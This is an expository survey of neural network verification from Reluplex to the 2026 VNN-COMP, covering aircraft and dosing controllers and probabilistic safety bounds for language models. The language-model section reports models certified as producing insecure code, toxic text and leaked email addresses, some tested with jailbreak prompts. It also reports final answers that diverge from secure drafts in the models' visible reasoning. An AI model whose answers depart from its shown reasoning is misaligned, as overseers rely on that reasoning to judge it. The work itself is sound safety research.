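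## How far verification scaled from 2017 to 2025

In 2017, verifiers could prove properties of networks with about 13,000 parameters (the numbers a network learns in training). By 2025, they could do so for networks with millions. But each proof still covered only a few inputs or inputs very similar to one another, and researchers found faults in several of the tools. Advocates of gatekeepers prefer to check an AI system's outputs partly because they doubt that anyone can verify a large network directly.

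### Reluplex and the aircraft networks

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on 45 networks from ACAS Xu, a prototype collision-avoidance system for drones. The networks took up less than 3 megabytes of memory and replaced a table of the system's advice that took up more than 2 gigabytes. Each network takes five measurements, passes them through 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers, and scores five possible manoeuvres. Earlier dedicated tools had handled only networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units.

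Reluplex extends the simplex algorithm, a standard way to solve linear equations and inequalities. Simplex starts with values that break some of the constraints and fixes the violations one at a time. Reluplex gives every ReLU two variables, one for its input and one for its output, and allows their values to be inconsistent until it fixes them. Suppose a toy network takes an input between 0 and 1, and we want to know whether its output can lie between 0.5 and 1. Reluplex starts with all values at 0.

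1. The output is too low, so the solver raises it to 0.5.
2. The output is the sum of two ReLUs, so the solver raises the outgoing value of one of them to 0.5.
3. That ReLU's incoming value is still 0, which breaks the ReLU rule, so the solver raises it to 0.5 as well.
4. The incoming value must equal the network's input, so the input becomes 0.5. Every constraint now holds, and the answer is yes.

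Reluplex could handle a ReLU without splitting it into separate on and off cases. In the experiments, it split a ReLU only after repairing it five times.

Reluplex answered all eight simple test questions with a four-hour limit, seven of them in under ten seconds. The best general-purpose solver answered three. The properties that mattered for the aircraft took much longer to check. Reluplex settled 166 questions about them, 130 with proofs and 36 with counterexamples, in about ten days of total computing time. Five more attempts timed out, and one successful proof about a single network took 50 hours.

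Katz and colleagues also tested local robustness around five inputs to one network. Running time rose steeply with the permitted distance, as the results for one input show.

| Permitted change to each measurement | Time to prove robustness |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6 seconds |
| 0.025 | 221 seconds |
| 0.05 | 22 minutes |
| 0.075 | 72 minutes |
| 0.1 | 4 hours |

Increasing the distance tenfold multiplied the verification time by more than 2,400. The size of a verified network is therefore not very informative without the size of the region the proof covered.

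### What NP-completeness means in practice

Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete by showing that a ReLU network can encode a famous logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle is a list of conditions on true-or-false variables. Each condition names three variables or their opposites and holds if at least one of the three is true. The task is to find values that satisfy the whole list. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can check a condition on q1, q2 and q3:

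y = 1 − ReLU(1 − (q1 + q2 + q3)).

The value of y is 0 if all three are 0, and 1 otherwise. A network that adds up the results for n conditions can output n only if some input satisfies them all. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether the output can reach n would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, along with thousands of other problems that computer scientists believe have no fast general solution.

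Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it once, but no general method is known for writing a short proof that none exists.

The theorem concerns the worst case, and verifying the aircraft networks took far less work than that. A network with 300 ReLUs has 2^300 combinations of on and off, or about 10^90. For the most time-consuming property, Reluplex made about 1.5 million splits across 41 networks, an average of roughly 37,000 each. After it had split about a tenth of the ReLUs, tighter bounds often determined whether each of the others was on or off.

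Network size is also a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe a set of test problems that encodes random 3-SAT puzzles as networks with 100 to 35,000 parameters. Another set comes from Relusplitter, a program that makes a network harder to verify without changing its behaviour. It rewrites the network so that more of its ReLUs could be either on or off.

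### Faster and tighter bounds

Most of the progress since Reluplex came from bound propagation, which began with the interval method. Intervals become useless within a few layers on networks that weren't trained for them. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) measured this in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*. They split the verification of digit classifiers over two graphics processors and used intervals for some intermediate layers to reduce communication between the processors. In a network with two layers of 256 units, the final bounds hardly changed. With four layers they changed by up to 5.6, and with six by up to 792. The bounds were still sound, but one that is loose by hundreds cannot prove anything useful about a classifier's scores.

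Gowal and colleagues solved this problem with interval training, which adapts the network itself. Researchers still use versions of it to produce image classifiers that verifiers can certify.

Linear relaxation improved the bounds by enclosing each ReLU whose input could be positive or negative between two straight lines. The upper line is fixed, but the lower line, which passes through the origin, may have any slope from 0 to 1, and the best choice depends on the property. For example, proving that ReLU(x) − 0.5x is never negative for x between −1 and 1 requires a lower line with slope 0.5.

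| Slope of the lower line | Resulting lower bound | Smallest possible value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5x | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5x | −0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The true minimum is 0, and only the middle slope gives a bound that tight. α-CROWN treats every such slope as an adjustable number and improves them all together by gradient ascent, much as networks are trained. This can tighten a bound without splitting the problem.

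When a single bound leaves a case open, branch-and-bound splits it into pieces and bounds each one. Older versions solved a separate optimisation problem for each piece. Since 2021, the leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, has instead used large matrix multiplications, which graphics processors do very fast. It can bound up to hundreds of thousands of pieces in one pass.

The 2026 competition gives a rough estimate of how much this adds. One entry, SuperSimple, searched for counterexamples and then tried linear relaxation with adjusted slopes, but never split a problem. It proved 544 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 1,982. Part of the difference is because SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor and entered fewer benchmarks. SuperSimple found almost as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN (1,007 against 1,182), so the advanced methods matter mainly for proofs.

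### Certified accuracy on standard images

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network labels correctly and a verifier proves robust at a stated ε. Ladner and colleagues report it for six recent classifiers trained with a descendant of the interval method. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes, and TinyImageNet contains somewhat larger ones in 200 classes. An ε of 8/255 allows each colour value in an image to change by up to 8 steps on a scale of 0 to 255.

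| Images and ε | Network | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy | Undecided after 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
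| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

The networks built to withstand changes of 8/255, which a person would barely notice, mislabel more than two fifths of the unaltered photographs.

The table also shows that computation now limits the results. At 2/255, the wide network is more accurate than the standard one but has a lower certified accuracy, because the verifier left one image in seven undecided for the wide network. If all of those images were robust, the wide network's certified accuracy would be 74.6%, compared with at most 72.6% for the standard network. Nobody can tell which network is more robust until a verifier decides the remaining cases.

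Improvement from year to year has been gradual. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, list the largest gain in certified robustness from each of 11 papers published from 2019 to 2026. The gains range from 2 to 10 percentage points. Adding them would exaggerate the progress because each is the paper's best result.

### The competition record

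Researchers have compared their verifiers in the annual VNN-COMP competition since 2020. The organisers run all the tools on rented machines of equal cost. A tool gets 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, nothing for running out of time, and −150 for a wrong answer.

The competition has grown, especially in the past two years. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) reports eight teams and 12 sets of problems in the main track. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams again, with 16 sets. The 2026 event had 13 tools and 24 sets, with 3,373 questions in total. α,β-CROWN has won every year since 2021, and in 2026 it answered 3,164 of the questions, or 94%.

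The competition still includes the aircraft networks. Some of the original runs took days or never finished, but tools now get 116 seconds for each of the 186 questions, or six hours in total. Faster hardware accounts for some of that change.

The runner-up in 2026 was Vibecheck, with 3,108 correct answers. Two people at Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It mostly combines known techniques, though its branch-and-bound solver may be new. AI systems can already build a verifier nearly as good as one that a research group has developed over many years, which may speed up progress.

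A score of 94% reflects a selected set of problems, so it doesn't measure how much of verification the field has solved. Participants vote on which problems enter the main track, and the people who propose them often choose the difficulty. For the vision-transformer problems, for example, the proposers removed images that a simple attack could break and images that a basic method could already verify. The organisers still list problems designed to track year-to-year progress as an idea for the future.

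Giving a verifier more time also seems to have limited benefit. Le and Cao note that in 2025 α,β-CROWN solved the vast majority of its questions within five minutes, and that the number solved levelled off after that. One would expect this if the remaining questions need exponentially more splits.

### The largest networks and their small regions

The largest networks in the competition have thousands of times as many parameters as the ones Reluplex verified. The input regions over which tools must prove properties of the networks vary just as much.

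| Networks in the 2026 competition | Parameters | What each question covers |
|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for simple control systems | 1,000 to 4,000 | every state of the system, described by 2 to 6 numbers |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | ranges of 5 measurements |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | changes of 1/255 to all 3,072 values in an image |
| Object recognition from a moving camera | 466,000 to 7.4 million | camera movements of about 0.01 millimetres or 0.00025 degrees |
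| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | a whole square of inputs, but only 2 numbers |
| Image generator joined to a checker | 500,000 to 68 million | small ranges of 5 numbers |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | changes to anything from one pixel to a whole image |

Many of the biggest networks have very few inputs that can vary. The image generators take only five numbers. The lattice networks take two, and most of their weights are zero. The networks that tools must verify over every possible state are tiny.

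VGG-16 is the exception, since it is a real classifier for ordinary photographs and some of its questions let all 150,528 values in the image change. But it accounts for only 18 questions. A tool could fail all of them and still answer more than 99% of the main track, so the overall scores are weak evidence about verification at that size. The competition has included a VGG-16 problem since 2022 and had added no larger network by 2026.

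Verification has scaled more slowly for transformers. They multiply varying quantities together, and these products are harder to enclose between straight lines than a ReLU is. The competition's vision transformers date from 2023. Their designers kept them shallow and narrow, with two or three layers and three attention heads (the parts that let one piece of the input affect another), and replaced one standard component with a simpler one. These networks label about 60% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. They are less than six times the size of the aircraft networks from 2017, although they have hundreds of times as many inputs.

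*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tests a much larger transformer, GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters. It checks whether small changes to the vectors that represent the input words could change the most likely next word. At a radius of 0.002, the method proved that they could not for 20 of 50 samples. Such a small region probably contains no other real sentence, because different words have clearly different vectors.

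The GPT-2 result is also weaker than a proof from a sound verifier, and is best read as strong testing around a few inputs. The method multiplies an estimate of the possible error by a safety factor. With a factor of 1.5, it passed 54% of the samples, but some of the approvals in its tests were wrong. With a factor of 2, no errors appeared in 450 checks on 150 different samples. If the samples were representative, zero errors in 150 would still be compatible with a true error rate of up to about 2%.

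Memory also limits the size of the networks that can be verified. A verifier has to store the network's weights together with large tables of bounds, usually on a single graphics processor. Vorobyov and Ilyushin divided this data between two processors. They computed bounds for a network with more than a billion weights and reduced the memory needed on each processor from 27 to 13.5 gigabytes. That network had only one hidden layer, and the experiment measured memory use without testing whether the bounds were tight enough to prove anything useful.

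A second technique, which stores the weights in parts without changing the arithmetic, produced a full proof for an image classifier with about 3.8 million parameters. During branch-and-bound, the adjustable slopes for each ReLU took up more memory than the weights, so storing the weights more efficiently will not be enough for much larger networks.

### Variation across random seeds

Training starts from random numbers determined by a value called the seed. Le and Cao trained ten networks to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection, changing only the seed. All ten reached about 99.4% accuracy. The researchers then gave α,β-CROWN five minutes to verify each network around each of 100 test images.

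| ε | Average share of images verified | Standard deviation between networks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |

Ordinary accuracy barely varied between the networks, with a standard deviation of 0.057 points, but the share of images verified differed by 83 points between the best and worst networks.

The researchers repeated the experiment with photographs of the surface of Mars that may or may not show frost. The standard deviation was smaller, at most 11.8 points. They also split the test images in half to check whether networks that did well on one half also did well on the other. The correlation was at least 0.97 for the digits but fell as low as 0.31 for Mars. Choosing the seed with the best test result would therefore be an unreliable way to get a robust frost detector.

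This variation matters when researchers compare training methods. It doesn't make a certificate false, because a certificate describes one trained network, which doesn't change. None of the 11 papers in Le and Cao's list reported confidence intervals, and their best gains were all smaller than the largest standard deviations in both experiments, so some of the reported progress might be luck.

The comparison is limited, though, because Le and Cao trained their networks in the ordinary way. Research on certified accuracy usually trains networks for verification, which could make the results more consistent. The MNIST figures also come from the narrow range of ε in which most images change from verifiable to unverifiable, where small differences between networks have the largest effect. Repeating the experiment with networks trained for verification would show how much of the published progress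 is real.

### Errors in the certifiers

A sound method can still give false results if the program implementing it contains a mistake. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) examined an existing certifier that uses a limit on how quickly a network's scores can change. If the winning label leads by 3 and the lead can shrink by at most 2 per unit of change to the input, no change smaller than 1.5 can alter the label. The researchers found three ways to make the program certify results that were not robust.

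The most damaging one used very small weights. Halving the weights in one layer of a ReLU network and doubling those in the next leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. When the researchers did this repeatedly to an ordinary digit classifier, the program calculated limits that were much too small and reported that the network was correct and robust on 98.42% of 10,000 test images at a straight-line distance of 1.58. The researchers found adversarial examples for 8,682 of the images it had certified.

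The program also certified any input whose scores were all equal, at any distance, even though the slightest change could break the tie. The third fault was that, with tiny enough weights, the calculated limit was rounded to exactly 0, which would mean that no change to the input could affect the output.

Tobler and colleagues reported the two programming errors to the developers and wrote a replacement certifier in Dafny, a language that lets a computer prove that a program meets its specification. It uses exact fractions, so rounding in its own calculations cannot make its results wrong. It handles only networks made of fully connected layers and ReLUs.

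Other work checks the mathematics behind a verifier. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2025) presents ProveSound, a tool that can automatically prove that a bounding method's rules are sound for networks of any depth, or find the error. According to the paper, researchers who propose a new method normally write this proof by hand, which is slow and takes rare expertise. ProveSound checks a short description of the rules, not the verifier's full code, so it would not have caught a programming mistake like the one with small weights.

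The competition has also exposed errors. In 2024 the α,β-CROWN team found that a rival verifier, Marabou, was unsound on the vision transformers because the commercial solver it relied on could report that no counterexample existed when there was one. In 2026, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect. Most of these 1,135 answers came from one unfinished tool with a late bug in how it reported counterexamples. α,β-CROWN gave only one incorrect answer.

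One new set of competition problems contains hidden counterexamples that ordinary attacks are unlikely to find, so it can expose a verifier that wrongly claims a proof. This is useful because the tools mostly return a verdict without a certificate in the strict sense, which is a proof that someone else could check. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring checkable proofs as a longer-term goal.

### Real numbers and rounded numbers

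Rounding error has been a problem since the beginning. Exact arithmetic would have made Reluplex at least ten times slower, so Katz and colleagues used rounded arithmetic. They measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and rebuilt the equations if it exceeded one millionth. They acknowledged that these checks increased confidence in the results but did not guarantee soundness.

Le and Cao cite a 2025 test designed to expose such errors, in which 3% of the verifiers' verdicts were wrong. They also note that in the 2025 competition the same verification could give different results on different hardware.

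The competition's organisers used to accept counterexamples that broke the rules by a tiny amount. But a property can hold exactly and fail once the permitted region grows slightly, so two tools could give opposite answers and both be counted as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample has to lie exactly within the permitted region. If the network's output misses the required condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool keeps its points, but the result does not count against another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues accept that this can't settle borderline cases for every computer, because the reference calculation also uses rounded numbers.

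The network that a tool verifies can also differ from the one that developers trained. Tools read networks in a common file format called ONNX, and Cordeiro and colleagues point out that the format has no formal definition. Its documentation describes convolution, one of the most common operations in image networks, in a single sentence. A proof about the ONNX file applies to the original network only if the conversion preserved the network's behavior.

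A proof that treats a computer's rounded numbers as exact real numbers can still hold on actual hardware if the rounding error is small enough. For example, if the proof shows that the right label wins by 0.1, and rounding can change the scores by no more than 0.001, the label is safe. Someone has to establish that limit, but this is possible, and the developers of the verifier PyRAT say it accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. Hatfield-Dodds's claim in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that such a proof's conclusions will be "completely irrelevant" is therefore too strong for most networks. His objection is much stronger when the margin is nearly zero or when somebody has built the network to exploit rounding, as Szász and colleagues did.

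### Two readings of the same curve

People who expect verification to keep scaling can point out that its main advances were general. Linear relaxation and branch-and-bound began with simple ReLU networks and now work on convolutional networks, transformers and networks that contain trigonometric functions. Each improvement in choosing slopes or splitting problems made many kinds of network easier to verify. A tool written largely by AI came close to winning the 2026 competition, so new ideas and good engineering may soon become more plentiful.

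Sceptics compare verified networks with the AI systems that people worry about. Hatfield-Dodds calls the weights of these systems "completely intractable to reason about" and says that even a very small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for formal tools to verify usefully.

We can roughly measure the gap by parameter count. In 2017, the aircraft networks had 13,000 parameters, while VGG-16, already well known, had 138 million, about 10,000 times as many. For the end of the period, we can assume that Hatfield-Dodds's "very small" language model has three billion parameters.

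| Network at the end of the period | Parameters | How many times larger the language model is |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, the largest in the competition | 138 million | 22 |
| Image classifier that Vorobyov and Ilyushin verified | 3.8 million | 790 |
| Largest vision transformer in the competition | 76,000 | 39,000 |

The gap appears to have nearly closed in the first row but to have grown in the last. The last row is the better guide for alignment because language models are transformers. All three ratios understate the gap, since the most capable models have far more than three billion parameters. For a model with a trillion parameters, each ratio would be about 330 times larger.

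How hard a network is to verify depends on its structure and training as well as its size. A network with a billion weights in one layer can be easier to bound than a small one designed to encode a logic puzzle, and Christiano's proposal depended on training large networks so that an important property holds with plenty of slack. But so far researchers have mainly trained small image classifiers and controllers for verification, and even these classifiers lose much of their accuracy when ε reaches 8/255. The growth since 2017 shows that general methods can handle much larger networks when few inputs vary or the changes are tiny, but it gives little reason to expect the same methods to cover the wide range of text that a language model receives.

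## Whether the proven properties have moved closer to behaviour

Some of the earliest properties that verifiers proved concerned behaviour. In 2017, Katz and colleagues tested local robustness and also checked whether a collision-avoidance network followed rules about what to advise in a given kind of encounter. Researchers have since proved that some neural controllers keep a physical system safe indefinitely, and have computed bounds on how often language models give unacceptable answers. These properties are closer to what alignment needs than stable image labels are. How much they help depends on who supplied each specification and what it leaves out.

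### Rules for an aircraft encounter

ACAS Xu bases its advice on seven quantities: the distance (ρ) and direction (θ) to the other aircraft, its relative heading (ψ), the speeds of the two aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advice. The designers allowed nine values for the time and five for the previous advice, and trained a separate network for each of the 45 combinations. Each network therefore takes only the first five quantities as inputs. It scores five pieces of advice ("clear of conflict", and a weak or strong turn to the left or right), and the system gives the one with the lowest score.

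One of the ten rules that Katz and colleagues tested is the ban, mentioned earlier, on "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. With distances in feet, angles in radians and speeds in feet per second, it reads:

if 1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960,
then score(clear) > the lowest of the other four scores.

Here v_own is the speed of the system's own aircraft and v_int is the speed of the intruder. A ψ close to 3.14 means the two aircraft are flying in opposite directions. Reluplex proved that this rule holds for all 42 networks it applies to.

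Another rule says that "clear of conflict" must never be the worst option when the intruder is far away and much slower:

if ρ ≥ 55,947.691, v_own ≥ 1,145 and v_int ≤ 60,
then score(clear) < the highest of the other four scores.

Of the 36 networks tested, 35 broke the rule. The researchers later judged this acceptable because the networks tend strongly to repeat their previous advice, even when the intruder is distant. The rule was stricter than necessary. Testing a different rule exposed a real fault, an input for which a network's advice differed from that in the table it was meant to replace, and the researchers planned to retrain that network. The verifier returned the same kind of counterexample in both cases, and people had to decide whether to change the network or the rule.

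The rules could be written because each input is a measurement with a unit. Aviation engineers also had a reference for good advice in the older table, which they had computed from a model of aircraft encounters. Image networks lack such aids, since no particular pixel stands for a pedestrian.

Even so, the rules are much weaker than a guarantee of safe flight. The first rule applies when the aircraft are approaching each other at more than 1,900 feet per second and are less than a second apart. A strong turn changes the heading by only three degrees a second, so the rule excludes an obviously wrong answer at a point when no turn could do much good.

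### Joining the network to its surroundings

Proving that advice prevents a collision requires a world model. *Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues) gives a small example in which a car drives along a straight road 6 metres wide. A crosswind pushes the car sideways and can change by at most 1 unit per step. The position sensor may be wrong by up to 0.25 metres. A network reads the current and previous sensor values and chooses a correction to the car's sideways velocity.

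If nothing changed, the car would drift as far in the next step as in the last one, so its next position would be 2 × current − previous. Adding the correction and the wind gives

next position = 2 × current − previous + c + change in wind.

The network has to satisfy only one condition. Whenever both sensor readings are within 3.25 metres of the centre line,

|2 × current reading − previous reading + c| < 1.25.

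Sensor errors can shift the first two terms by up to 0.75 in total, and the wind can add 1. The next position is therefore less than 1.25 + 0.75 + 1 = 3 metres from the centre, and the car is still on the road. The next reading is within 3.25 metres, so the argument applies at every later step.

A neural network verifier proves that a network controlling a car satisfies a condition. A proof assistant, which is software that checks each step of a mathematical argument, confirms that the condition keeps the car on the road. The two proofs are hard to connect because the network receives rescaled numbers, so that 3.25 metres becomes 0.90625. Daggitt and colleagues call the lack of a practical way to connect such proofs the "embedding gap". Their tool takes a single specification written in ordinary units and translates it for both programs.

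*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) presents VerSAILLE, a more general method for systems that obey differential equations. It starts from a control envelope, the set of actions already proved safe in each situation. For a car following another car, the envelope always permits full braking, but acceleration only under certain conditions on the gap and speed. VerSAILLE then uses a verifier to check whether the network chooses a permitted action in every state the envelope covers. If it does, the car never hits the one in front, however long the journey lasts. The conditions usually involve products and powers, which most verifiers cannot handle, so a companion tool called Mosaic breaks them into linear pieces and checks any doubtful counterexample exactly.

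Their main case study addressed the question that Katz and colleagues had left open, but for a related system that tells pilots to climb or descend. The property was that following the advice never leads to a near collision, defined as coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The envelope came from an earlier proof by a group that included Platzer. The networks were provably safe after two of the eight previous instructions considered, "do not climb" and "do not descend", but not after the other six. In one counterexample, a pilot who had been climbing at 1,500 feet per minute or more was told to descend, and a near collision followed six seconds later.

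The two positive results assume that the other aircraft is flying level. Without that assumption, the researchers found counterexamples in those cases too. Like earlier work, they also left out "clear of conflict" advice, although giving that advice wrongly is an obvious way for such a system to fail. In another case study, an airship controller performed very well on average but was provably unsafe over large parts of its input space, because unlikely gusts could make it fail. Teuber and colleagues say that a shortage of neural controllers that are safe over an unlimited time is now holding back further case studies.

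*Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of proof to dosing vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys at high concentrations and fail to cure the infection at low ones. A neural network chooses a dose every 12 hours based on the drug's concentration in the blood and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. The property is that the concentration never exceeds a toxic limit, C_safe, however long treatment continues.

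The proof uses a standard model of how the body absorbs and removes a drug. For a given patient, a dose D raises the concentration by at most k × D, where k is a constant calculated from that patient's absorption rate, elimination rate and blood volume. If f(c) is the dose the network gives at concentration c, it is enough to prove

c + k × f(c) ≤ C_safe, for every c from 0 to C_safe.

Suppose the limit is 20 units, the current concentration is 12, and each 100 milligrams adds at most 1 unit. The network may then give up to 800 milligrams. After the peak the concentration falls, so it is below the limit when the next dose is due, and the same argument applies. The inequality is linear in the dose, so the researchers could check it with Marabou, a verifier descended from Reluplex. They proved the rest in a proof assistant.

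Most of this specification came from pharmacology, but the researchers chose the range of patients, adults aged 18 to 89 who weigh 50 to 100 kilograms. The property covers only overdoses, so a network that never gave any drug would satisfy it. The model treats the body as a single container, although more accurate models exist, and the training data were synthetic. The proof also assumes that the network receives the exact drug concentration, whereas the car example allowed for sensor error. The proof's value for real patients depends on how well the simplified model describes them.

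### Bounds on what a language model writes

No physical theory specifies how a language model should behave, and the model normally samples its words from a probability distribution. Researchers therefore use a checker that accepts or rejects a finished response, and ask how likely the model is to produce an acceptable one.

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) computes sound bounds on the probability that a model's response to a given prompt is acceptable. The program explores the possible responses as a branching tree, always extending the most probable unfinished one. Suppose it has found acceptable responses with a total probability of 0.60 and unacceptable ones with a total of 0.15. The remaining 0.25 could be either, so the true probability of an acceptable response is between 0.60 and 0.85. The researchers count a prompt as risky if this probability is provably below 0.9,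 safe if it is provably at least 0.9, and open otherwise. This prompt counts as risky however much longer the search runs, because the upper bound is already below 0.9.

The study tested five open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, on 300 prompts per task. The prompts combined ordinary benchmark requests with instructions designed to provoke bad behaviour.

| Model | Insecure code: risky / safe / open | Toxic text: risky / safe / open |
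|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

Most of the certificates prove that a model fails. A third task tested whether models would reveal email addresses from a leaked collection. With 95% confidence, every model had more than a 10% chance of doing so on at least 42% of the prompts in the sampled distribution.

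The specifications came from existing benchmarks. The checker for toxic text is another neural network, the one for code is a set of pattern rules, and the one for privacy is a list of 3,294 addresses. The results cover responses of at most 32 word fragments (16 for privacy) at one randomness setting. The checkers take only the response as input, so they could not distinguish the healthy adult from the teenager recovering from anorexia.

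Wadhwa and colleagues also tested models that write out their reasoning before answering. Even when the reasoning contained a secure draft of the code, the final answer was certified risky in 22% of cases for one model and 49% for another. This mismatch is closer to alignment concerns than toxicity is, because overseers often judge such models by reading their reasoning.

The method behind these bounds takes little from bound propagation, though it does use the general plan of branch-and-bound. The program runs the model on exact text and adds up probabilities. The researchers say that existing neural network verifiers cannot handle a model that generates text by randomly sampling one word at a time.

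Other certificates differ mainly in which prompts they cover. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) computes a proven minimum for the probability of a harmful answer to a single prompt. Wadhwa and colleagues point out that such a minimum can show that a model is unsafe but never that it is safe. *Lumos* (2025) gives upper and lower bounds on the probability of a safe response for ten prompts, each combined with 50 randomly chosen jailbreaks, which are texts meant to defeat a model's safety training. For Llama-3.2-3B, the average probability was between 39% and 90%. On one prompt, the guaranteed minimum was 60% with jailbreaks and 21% without them, while the maximum was 100% in both cases. This probably does not mean that jailbreaks made the model safer, because bounds this wide are a poor basis for comparison.

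A certificate based on sampled prompts also depends on future prompts coming from the same source. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) sets out this condition for models that judge the safety of other models' answers. Its guarantee applies only while the judged model's weights, instructions, method of choosing words and prompt distribution stay the same. Any change to the certified distribution requires a new calculation.

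If 300 random prompts produce no failure, the failure rate on the distribution they were drawn from is below about 1% with 95% confidence. Lowering that bound to one in a million takes roughly three million prompts without a failure. If a model misbehaves only when a prompt contains a particular cue, and that cue never appears in the sampled distribution, the certificate can be correct and still give no protection against that behaviour.

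*Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (2025) avoids the problem by covering every possible prompt, including hostile ones. Its basic certificate limits the probability that the model produces a particular output y:

P(y | x) ≤ ε_y for every prompt x.

The developer defines which topics belong to the model's job, and the method uses a sample of off-topic outputs to estimate the largest such limit on the probability of any off-topic output. Of these certificates, this one is closest in form to what an alignment guarantee needs, because it requires no assumption about the prompts. However, it limits the probability of each output separately. If there were a million forbidden answers and each had a limit of one in 10,000, the limits alone would allow a model to give some forbidden answer every time. A model can also do harm while staying on topic, as when a medical assistant gives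 dangerous medical advice.

### How much of the input space robustness covers

Image certificates cover far less of the input space than the aircraft rules do. A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 values, each between 0 and 1. A certificate with ε = 8/255 covers at most 16/255, or 6.3%, of the range of each value, because the value can move in either direction. For the three values of a single pixel, the share is 0.063 × 0.063 × 0.063, or 0.025%. For the whole image it is

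(16/255)^3072 ≈ 10^−3694.

If a verifier certified 10,000 images and none of their regions overlapped, the regions would together cover about 10^−3690 of all possible images. Counting only images with whole-number brightness steps changes the exponent to about −3614, which makes no practical difference.

By the same measure, the rule about an approaching aircraft covers about one part in 40 million of its five-dimensional space, and the rule about a distant one covers about one part in 5,000. A third rule, against strong turns when vertical separation is large, covers a network's entire input space, but Reluplex ran out of time trying to verify it. Having few inputs made the rules easier to write and the regions far larger as a share of the space.

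Most real photographs will fall outside the certified regions. The regions' small volume doesn't prove this by itself, because nearly all possible images are meaningless static, and a set with almost no volume can still contain everything a camera will ever see. But a new photograph lies within a certified region only if all 3,072 of its values are within 8 brightness steps of the same certified image. Moving the camera by a single pixel can change the values along a sharp edge by much more than that.

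The reply is stronger in statistical form. If a verifier certifies 35% of 10,000 test images, the share it can certify among new images from the same source is very likely within about a percentage point of that. The verifier can also check each new image as it arrives. But the estimate holds only if the new images come from the same source, and an attacker may choose images that don't.

Another approach replaces the small regions with a description of plausible images. *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models*, by Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues, describes work in which researchers trained a generator to turn the state of a physical system into the images a camera might capture. A proof can then cover every image the generator can produce. The guarantee applies to real images only to the extent that the generator can reproduce them.

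Even inside a small region, the standard robustness specification is an imperfect substitute for correctness, because it only requires the label to stay fixed. Afzal, Gupta and colleagues, in *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, examined counterexamples found by α,β-CROWN and asked whether a person would call them mistakes. On one network for handwritten digits, the new label was a reasonable reading of the image in 79 of 695 counterexamples, such as a 0 that also looked like a 6. On one network trained on CIFAR-10, this was true of 35 of 615.

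### Why a certificate does not yet mean security

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, argue that this substitute can mislead people who rely on it. They call their central objection "detection without distinction". An image that an attacker has already altered can also receive a certificate, and an operator, unlike a researcher running a laboratory test, doesn't know the true label or whether anyone has tampered with the image.

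Suppose an attacker alters a picture of a stop sign so that a network classifies it as a speed limit sign. A verifier might prove that the network gives the same label to every image within 0.3 of the altered picture. The proof is correct, and the original picture lies slightly further away. Cullen and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a classifier ignores its input and gives the same label with probability 0.75. With a noise strength of 0.5, the formula for randomized smoothing certifies every image to a radius of 0.34.

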